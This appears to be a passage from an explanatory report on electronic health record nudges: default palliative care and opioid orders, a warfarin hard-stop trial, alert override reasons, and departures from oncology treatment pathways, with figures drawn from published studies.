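The default also narrowed the gap in referral between cancer types. At the control clinics, 17.2% of patients with digestive cancers completed a visit, compared with 5.5% of those with lung cancer. At the default clinics, the figures were 46.2% and 43.3%. If oncologists had been referring lung cancer patients less often because of clinical need, the default overrode useful discretion, but if they had been doing so out of habit, the default corrected it. The algorithm had classified patients in both groups as eligible, which favours habit as the explanation,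 but nobody outside the trial has validated the algorithm.

Among the 179 patients who died within 24 weeks, 6.5% at the default clinics received cancer drugs such as chemotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% at the control clinics. Guidelines count treatment this late as a sign of poor care because it rarely helps and often makes patients feel worse. The result is promising but uncertain, because only 20 patients received such late treatment and the p-value was 0.05. The share of patients who entered hospice only in their last three days did not differ significantly between the groups.

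The trial found no difference in quality of life or in how much patients felt heard and understood. Only 78 patients answered the questionnaires at 24 weeks, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The published confidence interval for quality of life excludes zero, which is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.68, so neither figure should be given much weight.

### What the request for a reason added

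By coincidence, 43.9% of patients in the default group saw a specialist in both trials.

| | Courtright and colleagues | Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Older inpatients with lung disease, dementia or kidney failure | Outpatients with advanced cancer |
| Selection | Age and diagnosis | Risk score, then a chart check |
| Time to cancel | Up to 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Reason for cancelling | None described | Asked for |
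| Cancelled | Under 10% | 10.5% |
| Saw a specialist, usual care | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Saw a specialist, default | 43.9% | 43.9% |

This table cannot show whether requiring a reason for cancelling had an effect, because the trials differed in almost everything else. Both defaults ended at the same level and clinicians cancelled about equally often, but this does not mean the requirement had no effect. The rate rose by 35.6 percentage points in the cancer clinics and 27.3 in the hospitals, but the difference of about eight points cannot be attributed to the requirement either. Inpatients with dementia and outpatients with lung cancer have different needs and different reasons to decline. It is also unclear from the summaries of the hospital trial whether its clinicians had to explain a cancellation.

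The coordinator is an even bigger obstacle to isolating the default's effect. At the default clinics, this trained nurse telephoned each patient with a prepared explanation and booked the visit, and the control clinics had no equivalent. Her work must account for some of the 35.6-point difference, but the trial cannot show how much.

For two years before the trial began, physicians at both sets of clinics had also been receiving reports that compared their referral rates with those of their colleagues. Because both groups received the reports, they cannot explain the difference between the groups. They may have strengthened the default, though, because an oncologist who opted a patient out knew that somebody was counting referrals. The reports alone evidently had little effect, since only 8.3% of eligible patients at the control clinics reached a specialist.

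Asking for a reason can increase visits mainly by discouraging opt-outs, so the opt-out figures put a rough limit on its effect. About half of the patients whose clinicians let the referral stand completed a visit. If clinicians had opted out twice as many patients without the request (62 instead of 31), about 15 visits would have been lost and the visit rate would have been about 39%, still far above 8.3%. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the default order and the telephone call. A proper test would give every clinic the same default and the same coordinator, and randomise only whether cancelling takes one click or a written reason.

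### Ten tablets, twenty tablets or a blank

A pre-filled prescription leaves the clinician more involved than an automatic consultation does, because the clinician has already decided to prescribe and has to sign. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. Half had new opioid prescriptions default to 10 tablets, which the researchers judged to be three to five days' supply. The other half kept their existing forms, which usually defaulted to 30 tablets or left the quantity blank. Prescribers at all sites could enter any number.

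The trial covered 21,331 patients. At sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, while at the control sites it rose from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 percentage points of the increase (interval 6.1 to 9.2) and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. The effect did not fade over 18 months, and the share of small prescriptions rose slightly in the last 12. A pre-filled number doesn't interrupt anyone, so its effect may fade more slowly than that of an alert.

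Prescribers still prescribed more than 10 tablets nearly half the time, so the default was easy to reject. It mostly affected patients for whom they might have prescribed 10 or 15 with equal confidence.

Over the 30 days after the first prescription, the total opioid dose, measured in milligrams of morphine, did not differ significantly between the groups. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that later prescriptions may have made up for the smaller first ones, or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. The second explanation fits the figures better. The estimated reduction was 14.6 milligrams in the first prescription and 15.8 over the whole month, so later prescriptions do not appear to have offset it on average, but the monthly estimate was less precise.

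For patients with worse pain, 10 tablets may have been too few. Bachhuber and colleagues compared the default's effect on patients prescribed stronger opioids, such as oxycodone, with its effect on those prescribed weaker ones. In the stronger-opioid group, repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points more and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. The total opioid prescribed also rose, by the equivalent of about five small oxycodone tablets. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers had not expected the extra emergency visits. Still, undertreated pain is a plausible explanation and a predictable harm of giving every patient the same starting number. The researchers recommend trying different defaults for stronger and weaker drugs.

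A default can also lose its influence if it is too low. Bachhuber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which prescribers ordered more tablets on average when the default was 10 than when it was 12. If a default looks wrong, prescribers may stop treating it as advice and follow their own habits.

Two emergency departments tried removing the number altogether, which makes prescribers choose one every time. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, studied an academic hospital whose form had opened at 20 tablets. The hospital blanked the field in January 2014 without telling prescribers, so nobody was trying to persuade them of anything. Here is how their prescriptions changed:

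| Tablets prescribed | Default of 20 | No default |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Exactly 20 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| More than 20 | 7.1% | 8.8% |

The form's default had apparently determined the quantity prescribed for about a quarter of patients. Without it, most of them would have received less and a few perhaps more. Santistevan and colleagues think the wider spread of quantities may show prescribers fitting the amount to the patient's pain. They also admit that each doctor may have replaced the form's default with a personal one, such as 12 for every patient. The study had no comparison group, and opioid prescriptions per 1,000 patients discharged fell by almost a third over the same period, so some of the change in quantities may reflect a general move towards caution.

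The Memphis study by Lord and colleagues appeared in 2026 but uses records from November 2017 to June 2018. After the hospital removed its 20-tablet default for oxycodone with acetaminophen, the average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. This study also only compares prescriptions before and after the change, at one hospital, when opioids were getting a lot of national attention.

After the default of 20 tablets was removed, fully qualified surgeons and all the emergency medicine staff cut their prescriptions by roughly five or six tablets, while trainee surgeons and the surgical department's nurse practitioners and physician assistants hardly changed theirs. If 20 tablets had simply been right for surgical patients, the fully qualified surgeons would presumably have kept prescribing that number too. Lord and colleagues think it more likely that the junior staff had learned to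 prescribe from the form and kept using its number. If so, a default can shape a doctor's later judgement, and removing it doesn't immediately undo that effect.

Removing a default doesn't always have much effect. Lord and colleagues mention two other studies that found little change. They suggest this was because those hospitals started with a lower default of 15, at a time when prescribers were already more cautious.

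### Ticked orders that doctors did not sign

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes default orders in the alert about blood pressure treatment in chronic kidney disease, whose override comments proved more useful than its menu. When a primary care physician opened an eligible patient's chart, the alert appeared with two boxes already ticked, one for starting or increasing a blood pressure drug and one for a blood test. It also offered an optional referral for a specialist's electronic advice.

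The physician had to accept the orders, defer the alert or choose a reason to override it before continuing. The study calls this a hard stop, though by the narrow definition it is required justification. If the physician accepted the orders, the software moved them into a basket, where they still needed a signature.

Physicians overrode about 60% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%. They often left the orders they accepted unsigned in the basket. They signed 33% to 39% of the accepted orders to start one of the two main types of drug, 12% to 14% of those to increase a dose, and none of the requests for specialist advice. They accepted the blood test after 28.2% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so a ticked box led directly to a signed test after roughly 9% of alerts.

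The most likely reason that oncologists let palliative care orders stand, while primary care doctors left these unsigned, is that doing nothing had opposite effects. The palliative care referral went ahead unless the oncologist cancelled it, but nothing was prescribed until the primary care doctor signed the order. The ticked box saved a click or two, but the default was still no treatment.

The alert was also poorly timed, appearing before the doctor had spoken to the patient or repeated the blood pressure measurement. One physician typed, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's name for such an alert). Prescribing a new drug was also more demanding than making a palliative care referral, because the doctor would have to explain the drug, watch for side effects and answer for the result. A referral passes work to another team, and the patient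 can decline it.

The alert may still have changed care. Physicians who saw it signed orders matching its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% under usual care, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many must have read the advice, dismissed the alert and written the order themselves, which is close to how an optional recommendation should work. They may have done so later in the visit and at a dose they preferred.

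Physicians had to give a reason to override an alert but not to defer it. They deferred 182 alerts, and deferred 18 of those again at a later visit. The researchers suspect that some physicians deferred to avoid answering the alert, though others may have been short of time.

In four cases, it appears that a physician signed a ticked drug order by mistake and the patient discovered it. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the researchers found them only where somebody had later cancelled the drug and recorded "error" as the reason.

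### Agreement or inattention

Courtright told Raeke that the default consultation was "generally acceptable to clinicians", and the National Institute on Aging, which funded the trial, drew the same conclusion from the low cancellation rate. The doctors plainly did not object strongly enough to cancel, but it is harder to say whether they agreed. Before the default, 16.6% of patients had a consultation, and with it doctors let more than 90% of the orders stand. A shortage of specialists may have lowered the 16.6% figure, but it probably does not explain the whole difference. Many doctors must have been willing to accept a consultation that they would not have ordered.

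Some of them may have been glad to hand over the work. In *I Don't Have Time to Sit and Talk with Them*, Courtright, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 hospitalists, physicians who look after inpatients, at seven of the trial's hospitals. They asked about patients with dementia, for whom doctors had cancelled the fewest orders. Lack of time was a strong reason for wanting a consultation, and some hospitalists also wanted one because they lacked confidence in their own palliative care skills. They favoured consultation more when the disease was very advanced or when the family and the medical team disagreed about the goals of care. That they had views about who needed a consultation is evidence against inattention as the only reason doctors left the orders in place, but physicians who agree to an interview may well be more engaged than the rest.

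In the cancer trial, the written reasons show that clinicians read at least the 31 messages they answered, but it is unknown whether they read the other 265. Staff had already checked the charts and removed patients who had died or entered hospice, so an inattentive clinician had few chances to make an obvious mistake. A clinic that copied the default without this check could get the same low opt-out rate and more bad referrals.

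One sign that clinicians are paying attention would be that they cancel orders more often for patients who don't need them. The Alabama allergy alerts failed a similar test, since prescribers overrode dangerous and harmless ones at almost the same rate. In the cancer trial, the patients whom clinicians opted out did not differ meaningfully from the rest, but 31 patients are too few to reveal anything but large differences. The most common reason for opting out was that the patient was not ill enough to need the referral. The algorithm had little information about how patients felt, so the clinicians may have been using knowledge that the records lacked.

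Hospitals could settle much of this with data that are easy to collect. The record system can log whether a clinician opened the message before the deadline, which separates those who saw it and let the order stand from those who never saw it. Independent reviewers could judge whether the order suited each patient in a sample, without knowing what the clinician did, and the hospital could then check whether clinicians cancelled more often for the patients judged unsuitable. Hospitals could also break down opt-outs by clinician, because an average of 10% could mean that everyone cancels occasionally or that a few doctors cancel frequently while the rest never look.

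Another approach is to make clinicians choose. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (Epistemonikos, 2023) describes a trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals in which a prompt asks clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to consult specialists. If most choose specialists when they have to pick, clinicians who left a default consultation order in place probably agreed with it more often than they overlooked it.

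A trial now under way at nine MedStar hospitals in and around Washington directly compares prompts with default orders. According to MedStar Health's *NEEDS-PC trial* (2025), each hospital moves from usual care to an alert that recommends a palliative care consultation, and six months later to an alert that the software has already ordered one. The first hospital was due to start in October 2025 and switch to default orders in April 2026. Tundra Space's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a target of 18,000 patients and a completion date of February 2029.

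Both alerts give clinicians similar information about the patient's needs, so if consultations rise much further under the second, the increase must come mostly from the default. But the alerts run in a fixed sequence, so clinicians will reach the default after six months of alerts, and some may have stopped reading them by then. Even if the result is clear, it won't show whether the default worked by saving clinicians effort or because they didn't notice it. To find out, researchers would have to ask clinicians, a day or two after an order went through, whether they remembered seeing it.

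## An alert on warfarin that could not be dismissed

Unlike a default order, an order that meets a hard stop does not go ahead if the clinician does nothing, so a doctor who closes the alert and moves on leaves the patient without the drug. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block of this kind in a randomised trial published in Archives of Internal Medicine in 2010. The block changed many more orders than the hospital's usual precaution, but some patients went without drugs they needed, and the university's ethics board ended the trial early.

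### Why the two drugs are risky together

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes and clots in the lungs. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause serious bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots.

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, can strengthen warfarin's effect. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, attribute this to several mechanisms. The antibiotic slows the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, displaces warfarin from the blood proteins that carry it, and disturbs the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting.

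Doctors don't always have to avoid the combination. Malone and colleagues mention testing INR more often and changing the warfarin dose. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) likewise says that lowering the dose and testing more often may be appropriate. Some patients also need this antibiotic, for example to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weakened immune systems.

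### What the prescriber had to do

Under an existing policy at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who prescribed these drugs together to warn them of the bleeding risk, but some prescribed both anyway, according to Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. In the trial, which covered two hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a new alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. Ninety-nine of the clinicians were nurse practitioners, and the rest were residents, doctors still in specialist training.

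HealthExec's *AIM Feature* explains that the alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy if they thought the need was urgent. The only option the alert gave a clinician ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through.

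Strom and Schinnar call the alert "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get past it without involving a pharmacist by entering prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic. This was a required justification with a single acceptable answer, and clinicians used it only seven times.

### How many orders changed

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, they counted orders that would have set off the alert.

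| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered warfarin | 78 | 121 |
| Reordered the antibiotic | 5 | 2 |
| Reordered both | 0 | 5 |

Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder. The 88% is a fall in the odds, taken from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is still a large effect. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

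The ten-minute measure is a poor guide to safety. A doctor who followed the alert's instructions by stopping the antibiotic and reentering the warfarin would seem to count as a failure, although the patient no longer had orders for both drugs, while a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success. The measure may also be unfair to the pharmacists, because it would not credit them when a clinician changed the order after a pharmacist's call half an hour later.

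### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The board's members had at first been so sure the alert would work that they questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians, even though this control group would still get the usual phone calls. They approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended consequences.

The checks found four patients in the alert group whose treatment was delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively when they should have. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The board judged this serious enough to end the trial on 13 February 2007, after about six of the planned seven months.

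The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, therefore said that none of the four was harmed, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had "caused harm". The two statements differ mostly in wording, since a critically ill patient who misses preventive treatment has run a risk even if nothing comes of it. The alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a necessary drug delayed or left out.

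The researchers did not count how many patients bled, so it is unknown whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The board's decision to end the trial was still reasonable. It had evidence of delays under the alert and none yet of fewer bleeds, and ending the trial meant going back to a phone call for everyone, which already gave some protection.

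A likely cause of the delays is that the block stopped one treatment without arranging another. A resident who is blocked during a ward round may plan to return to the order and then forget, or may take "completely prohibited" as final. When a pharmacist calls the resident, they can agree during the call on another treatment for the patient.

### Other hard stops and the ways around them

Powers and colleagues found 32 studies of hard stops. Care processes, such as ordering the right test, improved in 88% of the relevant studies, and health outcomes improved in 79%. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* swaps those two figures, but it also reports that only half of the studies that looked at patients' own health found a benefit. The 79% therefore probably includes results such as fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain, which save money and trouble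 without necessarily making anyone healthier. Other gains were clearly medical, including fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three, and the two worked about equally well in the fourth, which tested alerts reminding clinicians to renew orders for physical restraints. In the review, a soft stop lets the clinician proceed only after entering a reason, so in this report's terms these studies compared a block with a required justification. Blocks seem to change more orders, but it is unclear whether they are safer because none of the studies compared how often patients were harmed.

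Eleven studies reported unintended consequences. TechTarget describes several cases in which clinicians worked around the blocks. One organisation made clinicians state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note template. They avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. Physicians who faced a compulsory pain assessment often completed it in the quickest way, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory entries in the record.

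These workarounds can be worse than openly overriding an alert, which colleagues can see and disagree with. If a doctor enters a false value to avoid the alert, the next clinician may treat the patient based on that value, and the hospital's figures will show good adherence.

Clinicians don't always resent being blocked. Of ten studies that reported on users' experience, three found poor acceptance. Where acceptance was better, researchers attributed it to involving clinicians in the design and responding quickly to complaints, and in one case to how rarely the alert appeared.

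There is little evidence on how prescribing alerts of any kind affect patients. Of the 13 randomised trials that Bell and colleagues reviewed, ten did not report patient outcomes, two found a benefit, and the other was the warfarin trial. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed drug interaction alerts and found no significant improvement in the outcomes that matter to patients.

### When any reason is enough

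Wright and colleagues report that hard stops are rare even for severe drug interactions. Clinicians can usually override the alert, and the system either invites or requires a reason. To see which reasons clinicians gave, Wright's team collected a year of drug interaction alerts, about 3.1 million, from ten American health organisations.

The menus offered 177 different reasons in total, with as few as three at some sites and 100 at another. Half of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, mostly because hospitals used one list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians still chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times. For example, a doctor who was warned that two drugs interact could answer that the patient was not pregnant, and the order would go through.

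Three categories made up 78% of the reasons given: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Any of these may be true. But at nearly every site, a clinician who chose "will monitor" then had to order the monitoring separately, and nothing ensured that they did. Other clinicians chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", although the system did not necessarily notify that pharmacist or physician. Deferring in this way may do harm, because the prescriber can believe that someone else is now watching the patient.

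Clinicians also picked "see comments" or "other" 8,387 times, but these choices are useful only if the clinician typed an explanation. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters instead. They did not collect the typed comments, partly because their previous work had found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such fields.

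Two of the ten sites required clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. Clinicians at those sites overrode 93% of alerts, compared with 90% at the other eight sites combined. The sites used different software and different alerts, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that having to give a reason made clinicians reconsider and override fewer alerts.

That is unsurprising if nobody reads the answer. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians knew that colleagues could see what they wrote. A menu choice that nobody reads only adds a click, as with the allergy alerts in Alabama. The entry might later help to show that the prescriber knew of the risk, but it does little for the patient at the time, and the hospital learns nothing from it.

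### What angry comments revealed

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare in Boston was reading through alert overrides and noticed that some of the comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked whether the complaints were justified. They sampled up to 50 comments for each of the 120 alert rules that had drawn at least ten, and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic.

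They classed 62 of the rules as broken and another 13 as in need of improvement. Together these made up 27% of all active rules, and the true share could be higher because the researchers did not examine rules with few comments. But they called a rule broken if it wrongly triggered even one alert, so some of the 62 may have worked properly most of the time.

An alert meant to warn about low potassium in patients on digoxin, a heart drug, also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood cells had burst) instead of a number. Correcting this cut the alert from 977 appearances a week to 474. Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed carvedilol under a different class. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" A third alert prompted clinicians to order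 blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, only as eye drops.

In these cases the clinicians were right to override the alerts, and they had explained exactly why in their comments. But the record system did not normally send those comments to the people who maintained the alerts, so the rules kept misfiring. A hard stop built on the same faulty logic would have blocked correct orders until someone found the error.

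Irritable comments identified faulty rules better than the number of comments did. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of comments containing irritable words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. Ranking them by how often clinicians commented put only 8 faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than chance would produce. The hospital group now emails every comment to its alert team each day, with the irritable ones highlighted.

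*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes what daily reading of override comments achieved at the same group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there left 623,270 such comments between January 2019 and June 2022. One alert for anaesthetists warned that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had received no beta blocker, and a clinician commented that the patient had received one. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from this alert's list too. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

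Both organisations also put optional feedback links on their alerts, shown as smiling, neutral and frowning faces. Clinicians used these far less, but their comments went to the team at once. When somebody accidentally released a version of an alert that appeared for every adult patient, complaints through the links began within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the error within four hours. A hospital can therefore learn about bad alerts from optional complaints, without requiring clinicians to explain every departure. It does need staff to read the complaints, and Mass General Brigham's team included two physicians, four application coordinators and two data scientists.

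### When a block is defensible

A hard stop needs a stronger justification than a prompt that clinicians can answer and pass. The order it blocks should be almost certain to cause harm. Legitimate exceptions should be very rare, and a clinician whose patient is one should be able to get approval within minutes, at any hour.

Orders for daily methotrexate tablets come close to meeting these conditions. Doctors prescribe methotrexate once a week for diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and a patient who takes that dose every day by mistake can die. Daily doses are legitimate mainly in certain cancer treatments. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the United States advises hospitals to make weekly dosing the default and to require a hard stop on daily orders to verify an appropriate cancer diagnosis. The diagnosis distinguishes a correct daily order from a dangerous one,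 and an oncologist can supply it immediately.

The warfarin alert did worse on every count. Taking warfarin with the antibiotic makes bleeding more likely, but doctors can often manage the risk with INR tests and a lower dose. Exceptions were common enough that the designers built one into the alert. Clinicians had to phone for approval, and the alert's text mentioned this option only to those ordering the antibiotic. Yet most of the reorders were for warfarin, and two of the four patients whose treatment was delayed were waiting for warfarin.

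ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, so that clinicians have less need to work around them. Physicians and pharmacists are most likely to know which patients' orders a hard stop would wrongly block. Someone also has to follow up on the orders that clinicians abandon. Pharmacists at the Philadelphia hospital were already calling prescribers about these two drugs. If the software had sent them a list of blocked orders, they could have called the same day to ask what the patient was getting instead.

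## Reasons for leaving a cancer treatment pathway

Hospitals seldom read clinicians' reasons for overriding drug alerts, but cancer programmes look more closely at why oncologists leave a treatment pathway. The record of a departure may go to the committee that maintains the pathway, to colleagues who review the decision, or to an insurer that decides how much to pay. The same written reason can therefore have different consequences for the oncologist, depending on who uses it and for what.

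### One departure, step by step

Stephen Edge, a surgeon who oversees quality at Roswell Park Comprehensive Cancer Center, gave the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network an example of a good departure from a pathway. A woman with breast cancer had severe, unstable diabetes and a heart that pumped out only 25% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, less than half the normal share. Her oncologist saw no way to get her through the pathway's chemotherapy. The oncologist instead chose anastrozole, which lowers oestrogen, and trastuzumab, an antibody that attacks some breast tumours but can weaken the heart. Edge acknowledged that another doctor might, with hindsight, have chosen a different regimen, but he still called the decision good care.

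An oncologist using pathway software starts by entering the type and stage of the patient's tumour, its genetic changes, any earlier treatment and the patient's general fitness. *Lessons From the Front* (Jackman, Hamilton and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed with the technology company Philips. It displays the decision as a road map, where each answer leads to the next branch. The last page lists the recommended regimens and any clinical trials open to the patient.

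Roswell Park and City of Hope, a California cancer centre, both use ClinicalPath, which Elsevier sells. At City of Hope, clinicians see clinical trials first. If they choose none, the system records why and then shows the standard treatments (Bosserman, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*).

An oncologist who leaves the pathway at Roswell Park must pick a reason from a drop-down list and also type one. A single line would be enough for the woman with the weak heart. The oncologist can then order the treatment he prefers without prior approval.

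An oncologist who leaves a pathway may find it harder to order the treatment than to justify it. City of Hope lacked ready-made electronic orders for about 400 regimens, including some that its own pathways recommended. In an earlier project there, two analysts spent 1,248 hours building and editing 133 such orders, or more than nine hours per order. If a regimen has no ready-made order, someone has to write one, which increases the chance of a dosing error. This can discourage oncologists from leaving the pathway even when they are told that departures are welcome.

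### Who writes the pathway, and for how many patients

A national cancer guideline lists every treatment that meets the standard of care, and a pathway includes only some of them. *Rethinking clinical oncology drug research in an era of value‐based cancer care* gives an early example, a form of advanced lung cancer for which four regimens worked equally well. Pathway committees compare the regimens' efficacy and toxicity, and consider cost only if those are equal. An oncologist who leaves the pathway may therefore still be following the national guideline.

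At Dana-Farber, the committees are made up of pharmacists and physicians who specialise in the disease, and the physicians use the pathways themselves. The committees meet two to four times a year, soon after the major cancer conferences. Each pathway's medical director can call an extra meeting after a breakthrough or a safety warning. Before deciding, members see the trial results and the price of each regimen. Pathway users can read the minutes and watch a recording of the meeting.

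Insurers write pathways too. UnitedHealthcare's advisory committee consists of practising cancer specialists from outside the company, and the insurer excludes anyone with a substantial financial tie to a company that could benefit. It reviews its pathways at least once a year, according to UnitedHealthcare's *Cancer Therapy Pathways Frequently asked questions* (2025). Up to a year can therefore pass between reviews, which is a long time in a field where new drug approvals are a common reason for leaving a pathway.

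The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for American oncologists, published criteria for good pathways in 2017, which Edge co-wrote. The criteria cover how experts develop the content, how the pathway fits into clinical work, and how the programme collects and uses its data. Jackman and colleagues say that Dana-Farber works on the same three areas, though this is the hospital's own assessment.

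Cancer committees design their pathways for about 80% of patients, as the children's hospital in Philadelphia does. Kathy Lokay, who ran Via Oncology, the company behind what is now ClinicalPath, told a panel reported by the managed-care journal AJMC that committees build branches only for common situations. For other patients, the physician can leave the pathway by briefly explaining in writing why they are leaving it and what they will do instead.

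Over time, this design goal came to be used as a score. In a talk to pathway managers reported by HMP Global Learning Network, Edge said that programmes widely accept 80% to 85% adherence as the target, but that any such figure is arbitrary because none has been validated. Roswell Park's own data support his point. Its physicians followed the pathway in 87% of decisions about treatment given before or after surgery, but in only 78% of decisions about cancer that had spread. An oncologist who mostly sees patients with advanced disease would therefore score lower than a colleague who mostly sees patients with earlier disease, without being any worse at the job.

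### Review by colleagues

Roswell Park reviews every departure, but only after the decision. A team led by senior nurses checks whether the oncologist used the software correctly and whether the medical record supports the typed reason. Unclear cases go back to the oncologist or to a group of specialists. About 3% to 5% of the time, the physician had made a mistake in the software and the treatment was actually on the pathway.

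Roswell Park's *Decisions to Stray From Clinical Oncology Pathways Are Often Justified* (2020) reports that 84% of 2,997 treatment decisions for 2,389 patients at the centre followed the pathway. The common reasons for departing were a drug's toxicity, another illness, earlier treatment that ruled out the recommended drug, and newly approved uses of drugs. The researchers judged most departures justified. But the reviewers worked at the same centre, and their list of valid reasons, as reported by AJMC, included any other "clearly documented and reviewed" rationale, so a poor decision might have counted as justified if it was well documented. The review did not compare survival or other outcomes for patients on and off the pathway.

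When a physician at UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, wanted to depart from the pathway, the software sent the case to a colleague for review before treatment. The colleague usually decided within two days. This is a hard stop by the narrow definition. UPMC reports that across 22 sites in 2015, physicians followed the pathway in 91.3% of 6,965 decisions, and that reviewers approved more than 99% of the 605 requests to depart, which means they refused six at most. UPMC owned Via Oncology at the time, so it was describing a product it sold.

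The high approval rate might mean that the review was pointless, since hundreds of patients waited for a ruling and reviewers stopped only a handful of treatments. Or the prospect of review may have deterred physicians from asking to leave the pathway unless they had a strong case. If so, the number of refusals understates the review's effect, and some patients may have received the pathway regimen because their doctor did not want to argue or wait. UPMC could not tell which explanation was right because it counted only the physicians who asked.

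In 53.2% of requests to leave the pathway, the patient was too ill for aggressive treatment, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Adding a branch for frail patients might be better than sending each such case for review.

Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients, doesn't intervene when an oncologist departs from a pathway. Its roughly 300 oncologists don't need prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment) for any drug, according to *Internally Developed Clinical Pathways in an Integrated Health System*, an account of a 2021 talk by Tatjana Kolevska, who directs Kaiser's national cancer programme. The oncologists said they would use pathways only if they could select and order a treatment in five clicks or fewer. No commercial product allowed this, so Kaiser built its own.

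Department chiefs at Kaiser receive a report on each physician and are expected to talk to anyone whose pathway use falls below 50%, a lenient threshold compared with an 80% target. Because chiefs review overall pathway use rather than individual decisions, an oncologist who leaves the pathway for one frail patient does not have to justify it to anyone. A chief who sees only the percentage still has to ask why it is low, and the reasons are hard to reconstruct six months later if nobody recorded them at the time.

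### Departures that cost money

Until the end of 2025, UnitedHealthcare paid practices for following its pathways. Under its published terms, a practice could receive $1,000 for each pathway regimen it selected if it followed the pathway at least 75% of the time over six months and had at least five authorisations.

The threshold made some decisions far more expensive than others. Suppose the insurer offered a practice a pathway 20 times in six months. The practice would earn $15,000 if it accepted 15 times, but nothing if it accepted 14 times. If it had accepted 14 of the first 19 offers, departing from the pathway for the last patient would cost it the whole $15,000. The insurer measured adherence as the share of offers accepted, so a departure because of a patient's failing heart counted the same as a departure out of habit. Its guidance also told physicians to use independent judgement,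 even though doing so could cost the practice the payment.

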